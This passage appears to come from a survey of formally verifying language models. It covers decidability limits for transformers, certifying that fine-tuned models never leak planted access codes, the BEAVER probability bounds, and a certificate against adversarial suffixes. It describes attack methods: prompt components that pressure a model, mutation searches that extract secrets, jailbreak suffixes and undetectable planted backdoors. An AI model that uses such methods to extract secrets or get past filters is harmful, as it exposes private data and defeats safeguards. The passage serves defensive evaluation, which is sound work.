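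However, C-RASP is closer to what transformers learn. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on texts longer than those in their training data. The transformers handled the longer texts reliably if a C-RASP program could solve the task, and failed if none could. Altabaa and colleagues found exceptions to both patterns, but C-RASP matched 13 of their 16 results on longer texts, more than any other theory. So emptiness is already undecidable for a language that describes learnable behaviour fairly well.

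Transformers can also learn some of the multiplication that the undecidability proofs use. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, softmax transformers learned to judge whether the number of b's was at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. They were at least 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 tokens and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 tokens. But a network that is right 94% of the time does not implement the exact equations that the proofs need. None of these experiments shows that ordinary training produces transformers whose emptiness is hard to decide.

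Worst cases matter more when someone else supplied the model. A developer who downloads weights from a stranger cannot assume that the weights came from ordinary training, since the stranger may have edited them to make the model behave differently on one long, unlikely text.

Coarse weights don't remove the difficulty either. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a hard-attention construction whose weights take only three values. With $r + 2$ layers, it can run any given finite automaton on texts of up to $2^r - 1$ tokens, so 22 layers are enough for a million tokens.

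For the undecidable classes, the theorems rule out a single verifier that is sound, complete and guaranteed to stop for every transformer in the class. For the fixed-precision encoders, such a verifier exists, but it cannot run in polynomial time on all of them. The theorems imply much less about any one model. An argument specific to its weights may still show whether it accepts any text.

The theorems also do not exclude verifiers that sometimes return "unknown". Sälzer and colleagues note that the methods of Shi and Bonaert, which bound attention with straight lines, are incomplete and therefore outside the direct scope of their results. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, which may be easier to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few papers on verifying transformers and describes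 general results on when the problem is decidable as still unexplored.

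## Certifying that a language model never reveals a secret

Suppose a company gives a language model an access code and wants proof that no prompt will make the model reveal it. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) work out what such a proof requires and run experiments on models with planted secrets. They limit the length of prompts and answers, which makes every question decidable. They also specify how the surrounding program picks tokens and what counts as a leak.

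The system S is the model together with the rule for picking tokens. The environment E is the set of all prompts up to a maximum length, or a smaller set such as the prompts that fit a template. The system gives one answer to each prompt. An oracle defines the property Φ precisely. It is a fixed program that reads a complete answer and reports whether the answer leaks the secret code. The simplest oracle searches the answer for the code. A better one first undoes common encodings or translations, but it must still run in polynomial time.

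Feng and Stiller treat random sampling as a string of coin flips made in advance, so the same prompt with the same flips always gives the same answer. A prompt's leak probability $q$ is the share of flip strings for which the answer leaks. If the program always takes the most probable token, there are no flips and $q$ is 0 or 1. They ask two questions:

- Does some prompt leak for at least one string of flips?
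- Is $q$ at most τ for every prompt, where τ is a risk the developer accepts?

A prompt can cause a model to leak a secret and still satisfy a limit on how often it leaks. For example, a prompt that leaks the secret once in 10,000 runs is within a limit of one in a thousand.

### A formula inside a prompt

One prompt and one string of flips are enough to prove that a model leaks, because anyone can run the model on them and apply the oracle. Nobody knows of a comparably short kind of proof that works for every model that never leaks. Feng and Stiller show why by turning logical formulas into models.

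Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)". One can build a model that reads a prompt of three binary digits as the values of a, b and c, with 1 for true. It tests the three clauses by arithmetic:

$$a + b \ge 1, \qquad c - a \ge 0, \qquad b + c \le 1.$$

If all three tests succeed, the model prints the secret. If any test fails, or if the prompt isn't three binary digits, it prints a harmless reply. For example, the prompt 100 fails the second test because $c - a$ is −1. Of the eight prompts with three binary digits, only 010 and 101 pass all three tests and leak the secret.

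Adding the clauses "(a or not b)" and "(not a or b)" forces a and b to be equal. This rules out both leaking prompts, so the model never reveals the secret. Certifying this means proving that the five clauses contradict each other. The proof is short here because a and b must both be true, so the second clause makes c true and the third makes it false. For formulas with hundreds of variables, nobody knows a method that always finds a contradiction quickly, or even a proof system in which a short proof always exists.

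The same construction works for any formula, and the model is not much larger than the formula. Deciding whether a leak exists is therefore NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete when the model doesn't sample. If every safe model had a short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be equal.

These models are artificial, and each formula needs a new one. Feng and Stiller remove the need for a new model by using a single idealised transformer whose weights never change. The prompt begins with the formula, and the attacker chooses only the digits that follow. The transformer checks the formula in a chain of thought and then either leaks the secret or doesn't. Certifying that it never leaks the secret on these prompts is still co-NP-complete. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that a related search problem is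 NP-complete, namely deciding whether any prompt of limited length makes a given transformer produce a required answer.

The asymmetry between finding a solution and proving that none exists also appears in practice. Feng and Stiller ran the solver Glucose on 404 logical formulas, stopping each run after about a million dead ends. It found solutions for 100 formulas, proved 258 contradictory and left 46 undecided. With a limit 300 times higher, it proved 44 of those 46 contradictory and found no new solutions. The choice of formulas exaggerates the effect, because some belong to families known to be hard for this type of solver. One formula encodes the claim that 13 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are 12 holes, and Glucose needed 26.8 million dead ends to refute it. Such claims have short refutations in proof systems that can count. But if NP and co-NP differ, no proof system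 has short refutations of all contradictory formulas.

Designing a defence is harder still. The developer must decide whether some modification of limited length stops every leak while preserving a list of required harmless answers. A developer who guesses the right modification still has to certify it, and Feng and Stiller prove that the combined problem is complete for a class that contains both NP and co-NP. If the developer has a short list of candidate defences, the problem is co-NP-complete again.

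Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test detects.

### When the model samples its tokens

Accepting some risk makes exact certification harder. If the accepted risk τ is zero, a single leaking run refutes the claim, but if τ is one half, a verifier has to determine how many of the possible runs leak.

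In a version of the three-clause example, the attacker chooses only a, and two coin flips choose b and c. If a is 0, the answer leaks only when b is 1 and c is 0. If a is 1, it leaks only when b is 0 and c is 1. The leak probability is 1/4 in both cases, so the model meets a limit of 1/4 but not one of 1/5. With 100 flips, there would be about $10^{30}$ outcomes to count for each prompt.

Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification is complete for the class co-NP$^{\text{PP}}$ at every fixed rational limit strictly between 0 and 1. PP contains questions such as whether more than half of all coin-flip strings lead to a leak. Problems in co-NP$^{\text{PP}}$ would be in co-NP if a computer could answer such questions in a single step.

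Certification does not require counting if all the randomness comes in one final draw. If the model computes a table of probabilities deterministically and then samples a single token, one can add up the probabilities of the tokens that the oracle classifies as leaks, so certification is in co-NP. The same holds if more than one token is possible at only a few positions. But if sampled tokens feed into later computation, as in an ordinary chatbot, the counting problem can return. This happens even for one fixed idealised transformer with top-p sampling, a common rule that keeps only the most probable tokens.

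Another way to avoid counting is to assume that no prompt has a leak probability close to the limit. If some prompt's leak probability is more than 0.1 above the limit, or every prompt's is at least 0.1 below it, testing a suspicious prompt with 100 random runs gives the wrong result less than 14% of the time, and more runs reduce the error. This makes a given prompt easy to check, but a verifier still has to rule out all the others. A developer who chooses a limit also has no guarantee that every model will satisfy the assumption.

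### A class of transformers that is easy to certify

The hard cases above allow a model to carry out any computation. Feng and Stiller also looked for transformers simple enough to certify quickly. Whether a transformer qualifies depends on its number of attention heads. Each head computes one set of attention weights, and real models have many heads in each layer, each blending the tokens differently.

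Consider a transformer with a single head. At the last position, the head computes a weighted average of numbers from the whole prompt, and the model leaks if the average exceeds 0.6. The prompt has a fixed opening token and three places that can each hold x or y. Because the weights are positive, the average exceeds 0.6 exactly when the sum of weight × (value − 0.6) is positive. This sum has a separate term for each token:

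| Place | Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | fixed | 2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 1 | x | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 1 | y | 3 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 2 | x | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | y | 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 3 | y | 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The most dangerous prompt has the larger contribution at each place, so it is y, y, x, with a total of −0.2. Since even this total is negative, none of the eight prompts leaks. With 100 places, 200 such contributions would be enough to determine whether any of the $2^{100}$ prompts leaks.

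The method extends to models with earlier layers if those layers are local, meaning that each token attends only to itself and the few tokens before it. A token's contribution then depends on the tokens just before it, so the algorithm can't choose the token at each position separately. Instead, it uses dynamic programming, reading from left to right and keeping only the highest total contribution so far for each possible combination of the last few tokens. Two beginnings that end in the same few tokens affect the rest of the calculation identically, so the algorithm can discard the one with the lower total. The last few tokens of the prompt also influence the final head's weights, so the algorithm repeats the search for every possible ending.

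If there are $D - 1$ local layers with windows of $w$ tokens, each contribution depends on at most

$$R = 1 + (D-1)(w-1)$$

tokens. Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification takes polynomial time under these conditions:

- The vocabulary is fixed, and $R$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length.
- The local layers take polynomial time to compute, and their intermediate results have polynomial length.
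- One global head follows them, at a fixed final position, and computes its weighted average exactly with fractions.
- The sign of a weighted sum of the head's result and a constant selects one of two answer tokens, without sampling. No further feed-forward or normalisation layer comes in between.
- An explicit finite automaton defines the allowed prompts, which all have the same given length.

The limit of two answer tokens matters because certification is hard with three, even for a model with one head. A third token allows a model to leak the secret only when its score falls within a narrow interval. The score can be the sum of a chosen subset of a list of numbers, so the verifier would have to determine whether any subset adds up to a given target.

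Polynomial time can also be impractically long. Three local layers with windows of four tokens give $R = 10$. With two possible tokens, the algorithm keeps totals for $2^9 = 512$ combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need totals for about $2 \times 10^{42}$ combinations.

### Two heads or two global layers

Two heads produce two fractions with different denominators, so the verifier can no longer maximise a single sum. Feng and Stiller use this to encode the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Each digit of the prompt puts one number into one group or the other. If ν is the first group's share of the total, the model's score is very nearly

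$$\frac{4}{5} - \frac{1}{2+\nu} - \frac{1}{3-\nu}.$$

The score is zero for an equal split and negative for any other split. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8, putting 3 and 5 together gives zero, while putting 3 and 8 together gives about −0.0045. A small adjustment makes the score positive for equal splits only, so the model leaks the secret exactly when the prompt describes an equal split. Exact certification is therefore co-NP-complete for a single attention layer with two heads.

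This result depends on extreme numbers. The partition problem is hard only if the numbers can be very large, and then the score may differ from zero by an exponentially small amount. For any fixed number of heads, certification takes polynomial time again under either of two conditions. The first is that every coefficient is a multiple of one step size and none is too many steps from zero. The second is that the values being averaged are bounded and the highest score is known to stay a reasonable distance from zero. Floating-point numbers don't automatically meet the first condition, because they can be very small as well as very large.

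Two global layers with one head each are hard without such extreme numbers. Suppose a coach wants to split players into two teams so that at least $K$ pairs of rivals are on opposite teams. The prompt contains one digit for each player, 0 for one team and 1 for the other. For a pair of rivals, let $z$ be the sum of their digits. Attention computes averages, so the first layer can produce fractions with $z + 3$ and $z + 4$ in the denominator. The expression

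$$\frac{480}{z+4} - \frac{300}{z+3} - 20$$

is 0 when $z = 0$, 1 when $z = 1$ and 0 when $z = 2$, so it detects whether the rivals are on different teams. Two padding tokens in the prompt hold the two fractions for each pair. The second layer averages them at the last position, and the model leaks if the result shows that at least $K$ pairs are apart.

Certifying this model means proving that no division into teams separates $K$ pairs, a co-NP-complete problem. Feng and Stiller need no feed-forward or normalisation layers. The vocabulary is fixed, the numbers have only logarithmically many digits, and the score stays at least one over a polynomial away from zero. But each token's list of numbers gets longer as the number of players grows, so the result covers a family of transformers, not one trained model.

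The important difference from the easy class is that the first layer reaches across the whole prompt. Feng and Stiller also argued that the logarithmic limit on $R$ is close to the best possible, but that argument assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which was disproved a month after they published. Their co-NP-completeness results do not depend on it.

Ordinary chatbots have many global layers and many heads, so they fall well outside the easy class, and the fast algorithm does not apply to them. This doesn't prove that any particular chatbot is hard to certify.

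### Secrets planted in real models

For the experiments, Feng and Stiller invented 16-character access codes, each linked to a project name. They fine-tuned models to know the codes and to refuse requests for them. The oracle removes spaces and punctuation from an answer and searches it for the complete code. It also decodes any base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, and searches again. Each character has 32 possible values, so there are $2^{80}$ possible codes and a lucky guess is extremely unlikely.

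To learn exactly which prompts leak, they wrote eight versions of each of four components: a role, a request, an output format and some pressure to answer. All combinations give $8^4 = 4{,}096$ prompts for each code. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two open models with about 8 and 32 billion parameters, at three levels of refusal training and with eight codes at each level. This makes 48 cases. The models always took the most probable token and ran on one prompt at a time:

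| Model | Requests covered by refusal training | Codes leaked, of 8 | Leaking prompts, of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | direct requests, attributes of the code | 5 | 217 |
| Qwen3-8B | also encoded requests | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | also harmless related requests | 2 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B | direct requests, attributes of the code | 8 | 1,084 |
| Qwen3-32B | also encoded requests | 7 | 997 |
| Qwen3-32B | also harmless related requests | 8 | 141 |

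Of the 48 cases, 30 leaked. The original models, which had never seen the codes, leaked none. For Qwen3-32B, far fewer prompts leaked a code after the broadest refusal training than after the narrowest, but at least one prompt still leaked each of the eight codes. A developer who measured only the average leak rate would see a large improvement, even though no code was fully protected.

The 30 leaking cases had from 1 to 722 leaking prompts each, and 13 of them had at most seven. Feng and Stiller calculated that an auditor who tests 256 prompts chosen uniformly at random, one sixteenth of the domain, would miss every leak in an expected 41% of the 30 cases. If only one prompt leaks, the chance of missing it with that sample is almost 94%, and the auditor would need to check 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

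Choosing prompts more cleverly helped only to a limited extent. One method favoured components that had already appeared in leaking prompts. With 256 evaluations, it found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice, but in about 43% of cases it found none. The method could favour these components only after finding a first leak, by which point the auditor already knew that the model was unsafe.

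In a separate experiment, Feng and Stiller let a program mutate and recombine prompts, without restricting it to the 4,096. It attacked 423 pairs of a code and a fine-tuned Qwen3, Gemma or GLM model. The average share of codes it failed to recover fell from 82% after 16 queries to 51% after 256, and was still falling with each doubling of the number of queries. The program had an advantage over a real attacker because it was told how much of the true code each answer contained. Even so, it failed to recover 15 codes that were also in the complete check, and ten of them leaked there.

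### The same model run in batches

Feng and Stiller also ran every prompt in groups of eight, as programs often do to save time. The total hardly changed, from 2,485 leaking prompts to 2,489. But the two runs disagreed about 342 of the 2,658 prompts that leaked in at least one of them. For one code in Qwen3-8B, one prompt leaked in the batched run and none leaked when prompts were run one at a time, so the complete check gave opposite results for the same weights.

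They did not isolate the cause. Rounding is a likely one, since batching can change the order of additions. A tiny difference can change which token ranks first, and all later tokens depend on that token. When they repeated the single-prompt run in the same order, all 262,144 answers were the same as before, including those of the original models.

Each complete check is a proof by exhaustion, like running a filter on every misspelling of a question. Its S includes how the program runs the model, so a developer who certified the single-prompt version and then served users in batches would be deploying a system that the proof doesn't cover. The mutation program also recovered the disputed code with its own prompt, so the model did contain it.

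### What a failed search for leaks can prove

Feng and Stiller calculate that if 256 different prompts, chosen at random from the 4,096, all pass, then at most 46 of the 4,096 (1.1%) leak, with 95% confidence. This claim would have been true of 20 of the 30 leaking cases, because they had 46 leaking prompts or fewer. An adaptive search doesn't support even this claim, because its prompts are not a random sample.

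An auditor who learns only whether each answer leaks the secret must test every prompt to be certain that the model never leaks it, because any untested prompt might produce a leak. Testing every prompt was feasible for 4,096 prompts, but it is infeasible for all prompts of 20 tokens. A proof covering that many prompts has to use knowledge of how the model computes, as the dynamic programming did.

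The experiments do not test the theorems, which concern idealised transformers and the worst case. The complete check covered two models, with one round of fine-tuning for each level of refusal training. Feng and Stiller did not measure whether the model still stored the code in the 18 cases without a leak. In some cases it may have learned to refuse, while in others it may have failed to learn the code or lost it.

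### The limits of an exact leak criterion

With an oracle, a developer can enforce the property as well as check it, by running the oracle on every answer and replacing any leaking answer with a fixed safe one. Feng and Stiller point out that this filter guarantees that no prompt produces a leak, whatever the model does, and the proof doesn't involve the model's weights. For leaks that the oracle recognises, the developer therefore needs to certify the model itself only where they can't rely on the filter, for example if other people can download the weights and run them without it.

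The filter and the certificate miss the same leaks. The oracle in the experiments accepts an answer that gives the first 15 characters of a code, or one that gives the code with every letter shifted by one place in the alphabet. It also checks each answer separately, so two answers that each reveal half the code would both pass.

An oracle must usually be given the secret, too. Feng and Stiller tried a detector that only looked for text in the format of a code. It flagged 11,400 of 26,854 stored answers, but 4,974 of the flagged answers contained a wrong code. A developer worried about private details in the training data may have no list of them to give the oracle.

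One could define a leak by what a reader can work out from the answer, but then Φ depends on the reader. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) studies a similar definition, in which a message is harmful if it leads its recipient to a harmful action. No algorithm can decide which messages are harmful if the recipient exactly executes any program a message describes, with unlimited time and memory. People don't execute messages this way, and a time limit would make the question decidable, but a developer would still need an exact model of the reader.

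## Bounding the probability of a bad answer to one prompt

Feng and Stiller could check every prompt in their experiment because the models always took the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one answer. Chatbots usually sample tokens instead, so even one prompt has many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{165}$ texts of 32 tokens. Plain sampling can produce any of them, so we can hope to prove only that bad answers are rare.

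*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name that bounds the probability of a bad answer to one prompt. E is the prompt, and S is the model together with plain sampling and a maximum answer length. An oracle, like the program that searched for access codes, judges each complete answer. Φ is a statement about probability, such as "the oracle accepts at least 90% of answers". Computing the exact probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, and this kind of counting is what makes exact certification so hard for models that sample. BEAVER can instead stop at any point and return a lower and an upper bound.

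### A tree of partial answers

Take a toy model whose vocabulary contains only 4, 2 and a marker that ends the answer. The secret is 42, so the oracle rejects every answer in which a 2 directly follows a 4. The surrounding program stops the model after three tokens. These are the probabilities of the next token:

| Answer so far | 4 | 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
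| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers, and the ends of its branches form the frontier. The tree starts with only the empty answer, which has probability 1, and the bounds start at 0 and 1. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of the possible first tokens. If the end marker comes first, the answer is complete and harmless, so BEAVER adds its probability of 0.2 to the lower bound. The branches "4" and "2" stay open.

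BEAVER always expands the most probable open branch, which is now "4". The model continues it with a 2 with probability 0.3, so an answer begins with 42 with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. No later token can undo the leak, so BEAVER drops the whole branch and subtracts 0.15 from the upper bound. The first four passes go like this:

| Pass | Expanded | Accepted | Rejected | Still open | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
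| 1 | nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 4 (0.50), 2 (0.30) | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2 (0.30), 4 4 (0.10) | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 2 4 (0.12), 4 4 (0.10), 2 2 (0.03) | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| 4 | 2 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 4 4 (0.10), 2 2 (0.03) | 0.66 to 0.79 |

The oracle therefore accepts between 66% and 79% of this model's answers, and at least 21% of all its answers leak the secret. The gap between the bounds, 13 percentage points, is the total probability of the two open branches. Two more passes would settle both branches and make the bounds equal.

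The user sets a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when no open branch has a probability above it. With a tolerance of 0.1, it stops after the fourth pass. The final gap can be much larger than the tolerance, because many improbable branches can add up to a large probability.

Suresh and colleagues prove that no method that starts from the empty tree and expands one branch per pass can reach the tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. A partial answer is never more probable than its beginning, so every such method has to expand all the partial answers above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. Partial answers of the same length exclude each other, so with a tolerance of 0.001, fewer than 1,000 of any one length can be above it. For answers of up to 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes, however large the vocabulary is.

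With a real vocabulary, each expanded branch would still have about 150,000 children. BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable and adds the probability of the rest to the upper bound, as if the oracle would accept every answer that continues from them. This slightly widens the gap between the bounds but keeps them sound.

### Results for five models

Suresh and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection that combines ordinary test requests with instructions pressing the model to misbehave. They call a prompt risky if BEAVER proves that the oracle rejects more than 10% of the answers, and safe if it proves that the oracle accepts at least about 90%. All other prompts stay undecided. Each row of this table adds up the five models, which makes 1,500 checks:

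| Task | Longest answer | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Mean forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 19 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 1,139 |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | 538 |

Each check took a few seconds for email addresses and about two minutes for the other tasks, with 32 checks running at once on one graphics processor, or two for the largest model.

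BEAVER proves risk more easily than safety. It can count every continuation of a bad beginning as bad, but it has to follow acceptable answers to the end because the model may still go wrong later. There are often too many acceptable answers to follow. In a separate test on models that reason before they answer, one model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 cases, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of them. A refusal can have many wordings, each too improbable for BEAVER to follow. The same problem explains most of the undecided code prompts. Only 126 of the 1,500 code checks ran out of their budget of 2,500 passes. The others reached the tolerance, often with a wide gap left between the bounds.

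Lowering the tolerance leaves fewer prompts undecided but requires more passes. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, going from 0.01 to 0.0001 on the code task reduced the undecided prompts from 176 to 99 of 300 and raised the average number of passes from 219 to 6,126.

Two Qwen3 models received 216 of the 218 safe verdicts for toxicity, while the other three models received two in 900 checks. A prompt can be called "safe" even if up to a tenth of the answers to it may be bad, a rate that a company could hardly accept for its access codes.

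Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier given the same budget. The sampling verifier draws complete answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it has drawn. BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampling verifier on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code. On email addresses, the two certified practically the same number, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes.

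The factor of 7.6 depends on an unusual use of sampling, in which sampled answers tighten an exact bound by their own probabilities. Toxic answers can be worded in so many ways that a random draw almost never has a large enough probability to move the bound. Anyone willing to accept a small chance of error can instead count the toxic answers in a sample. With 2,500 passes, a model can generate at least 78 answers of 32 tokens. If half of those are toxic, standard statistics gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above a third, and the prompt is clearly risky. BEAVER's real advantage over sampling is that its bounds have no such chance of error.

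### Running the network instead of encoding it

The verifiers in the competition struggled with transformers of about 70,000 parameters, while BEAVER works on models with 70 billion. BEAVER runs the network on one exact input at a time, as a chatbot does, rather than on ranges of inputs, so it doesn't need a formal representation of attention. A larger model makes each pass slower but doesn't necessarily require more passes, because the number depends mainly on how many different answers the model is fairly likely to give. On toxicity, the model with 70 billion parameters needed 511 passes on average, and the one with 4 billion needed 560.

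Unlike Feng and Stiller's certificates, which make a claim about all prompts, BEAVER's result holds only for one exact prompt. Changing the prompt, even by adding a comma, requires a new check.

The result also depends on how the surrounding program picks tokens. Many chatbots first sharpen the probabilities by making likely tokens likelier and dropping unlikely ones. With one common sharpening setting, BEAVER certified 189 of 300 code prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B and left nine undecided. Under plain sampling, it certified 53. Sharpening concentrated the probability on fewer texts, so BEAVER could follow more of them to the end. But 142 of the 300 verdicts changed, so a developer should verify the model with the setting that users will get.

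BEAVER runs the real network, so rounding does not create a mismatch between a mathematical model and the program, but it does make the results slightly unstable. When Suresh and colleagues repeated the same checks, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed because the software that runs the model did not return exactly the same probabilities each time. The bounds are proofs about the probabilities that BEAVER received in that run.

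One practical limit is that BEAVER needs the probability of every candidate token, which companies that offer a model only over the internet usually don't reveal. Another is length, since 32 tokens is only a sentence or two. For models that write a long chain of thought first, Suresh and colleagues sampled the chains at random and bounded the probability only for the short answer that followed each one.

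### What the oracle decides

BEAVER treats the oracle as a black box, so it works with any program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. This avoids the lack of a formal definition of harm, but the proof then covers only the program's verdicts.

The email oracle looks for any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron archive. The prompts give five people's names and addresses at one domain and ask for a sixth person's address. If the five follow a pattern, such as firstname.lastname, the model can guess the sixth without ever having seen it. The oracle counts a correct guess as a leak. It probably also counts a model that repeats one of the five addresses in the prompt. It ignores real addresses that are not on the list.

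For code, the oracle applies 26 text patterns and 38 patterns of program structure that often indicate a security hole. It can check only the code it is given, so an unfinished draft can pass. In an experiment with reasoning models, one model drafted code in its chain of thought that passed the oracle in 164 cases, and BEAVER certified the answer as risky in 80 of them. In the cases that Suresh and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped just before the line where the insecure code belonged, not because the model planned secure code and then wrote something else.

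The toxicity oracle is a neural network called Detoxify, which scores a text from 0 to 1. The oracle rejects an answer if any opening portion of it scores at least 0.5, so an answer that quotes an insult to condemn it may fail as soon as the insult appears. The results also depend on the cutoff, which defines what counts as toxic. In an earlier test on 318 prompts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one Llama model from 243 to 201.

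Suresh and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same oracles, so if the oracles are unreliable, all benchmarking is too. That is a fair defence of replacing benchmarks with BEAVER, but a weaker one of the word "certified", because a bound with three decimal places suggests a precision that Detoxify does not have.

Word lists are an even cruder way to judge whether an answer is harmful. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked a model which Python packages would help to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. Their oracle classified an answer as harmful if it contained one of three names, among them Scapy, a general tool for network traffic. This test would count a refusal that warned against using Scapy as harmful and would miss detailed instructions that named none of the three.

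Their method searches a similar tree but adds up only the probabilities of harmful answers. To find them, it compares the network's internal numbers for harmful and harmless example answers and favours branches that resemble the harmful ones. The bound holds even if this comparison steers the search to the wrong branches, because the method counts only answers that the oracle has rejected. For the Wi-Fi question, the method gave a lower bound of $4.3 \times 10^{-8}$ on the probability of a harmful answer in one setting. Because it gives only a lower bound, the method can never certify a prompt as safe.

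### What a confidence level adds and lacks

Random sampling found no harmful answer to the Wi-Fi question with the same budget. The usual statistical tool in this field is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which turns a count of failures into a range for the true failure rate. If $n$ random answers contain no failure, the 95% interval runs from 0 to

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

If all 100 sampled answers are harmless, the upper end of the interval is about 3.6%. The lower end stays at zero no matter how many harmless answers one samples, so the interval can't show that a rare failure exists until someone has seen one.

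Sampling also works for prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing random prompts. To test whether a chatbot stays safe in a long conversation, for example, one can draw a graph in which each point is a question and lines join questions with related meanings. A random walk through the graph produces a conversation that moves naturally from one question to the next. The program draws many conversations independently, an oracle judges the replies, and the count of good replies gives an interval. The method needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it works for any chatbot that answers questions over the internet. In one test, a model that interprets pictures for self-driving cars gave safe advice at most 10% of the time when the car was turning right in the rain.

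The 95% means that if many auditors each drew their own sample, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value, but no auditor could tell whether theirs did. BEAVER's bounds always contain the true value. However, the statistical certificate covers a whole collection of prompts, which BEAVER alone cannot do.

The two work well together. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER to judge randomly drawn prompts and concluded, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts. Suresh and colleagues instead estimated the share of prompts that are risky. A risky email prompt makes the model print a listed address more than a tenth of the time. Gemma-3-12B had the fewest of the five models, 145 of 300, which gives a 95% interval of 43% to 54%. So at least 42% of the email prompts in the collection are risky for each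 model. For insecure code, the figure is at least 27% for every model. For toxicity, it ranges from about 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

Only the lower ends of these intervals bound the true share of risky prompts. BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share may be above the upper end.

The figures also hold only for the chosen collection of prompts. All 10,000 email prompts vary a single cover story, in which the model has to repair a damaged database. A different story might work much better or not at all. A share is also little help in judging the risk from an attacker, who will search for a prompt that works instead of drawing one at random.

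### A certificate that covers every suffix

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cover an attacker's choices without sampling them. They defend against attacks that append apparent gibberish to a harmful request, which can make a model comply. Their defence uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to 20 tokens removed. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

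If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the program also rejects that request with any suffix of up to 20 tokens, because one of the shortened versions it checks is the original request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 21 checks cover about $10^{94}$ suffixes. The proof doesn't depend on the filter's weights, or even on the filter being a neural network.

Sampling is needed only to estimate how often the filter detects the original requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, it detected 92% of a standard set of harmful prompts. Llama 2's answers to the same prompt could vary, so Kumar and colleagues drew 60,000 samples to estimate this rate to within one percentage point, with 99.9% confidence. A smaller classifier trained for the task detected every prompt in the set, and this rate needed no sampling because the classifier always gave the same answer to the same prompt.

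The defence can cause false alarms, because a harmless prompt may have an alarming beginning. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" begins with "How do I kill". In the tests, the version with Llama 2 still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly. The computation required rises steeply if the attacker can scatter the extra tokens through the prompt instead of appending them. For a prompt of 50 tokens, the program would have to check more than $10^{13}$ shortened versions.

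The certificate doesn't cover rewordings, because deleting tokens from a paraphrase does not restore the original request. It also applies only to the filter's label, so if the filter misses a request, the certificate doesn't limit what the chatbot may answer.

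## Proofs about small transformers and simplified stand-ins

The suffix certificate of Kumar and colleagues holds for any filter because its proof doesn't depend on how the filter works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead studied the weights of a small transformer to find out what procedure it had learned, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They used that knowledge to shorten proofs about the transformer.

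The transformer reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward step. In the main experiment K is 4, so E consists of $64^4$ = 16,777,216 sequences, all equally likely. Φ is the statement that the transformer answers at least a share $b$ of them correctly. The aim is to prove the highest possible $b$ with the least computation. Gross and colleagues trained the transformer 151 times from different random seeds, and the trained models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

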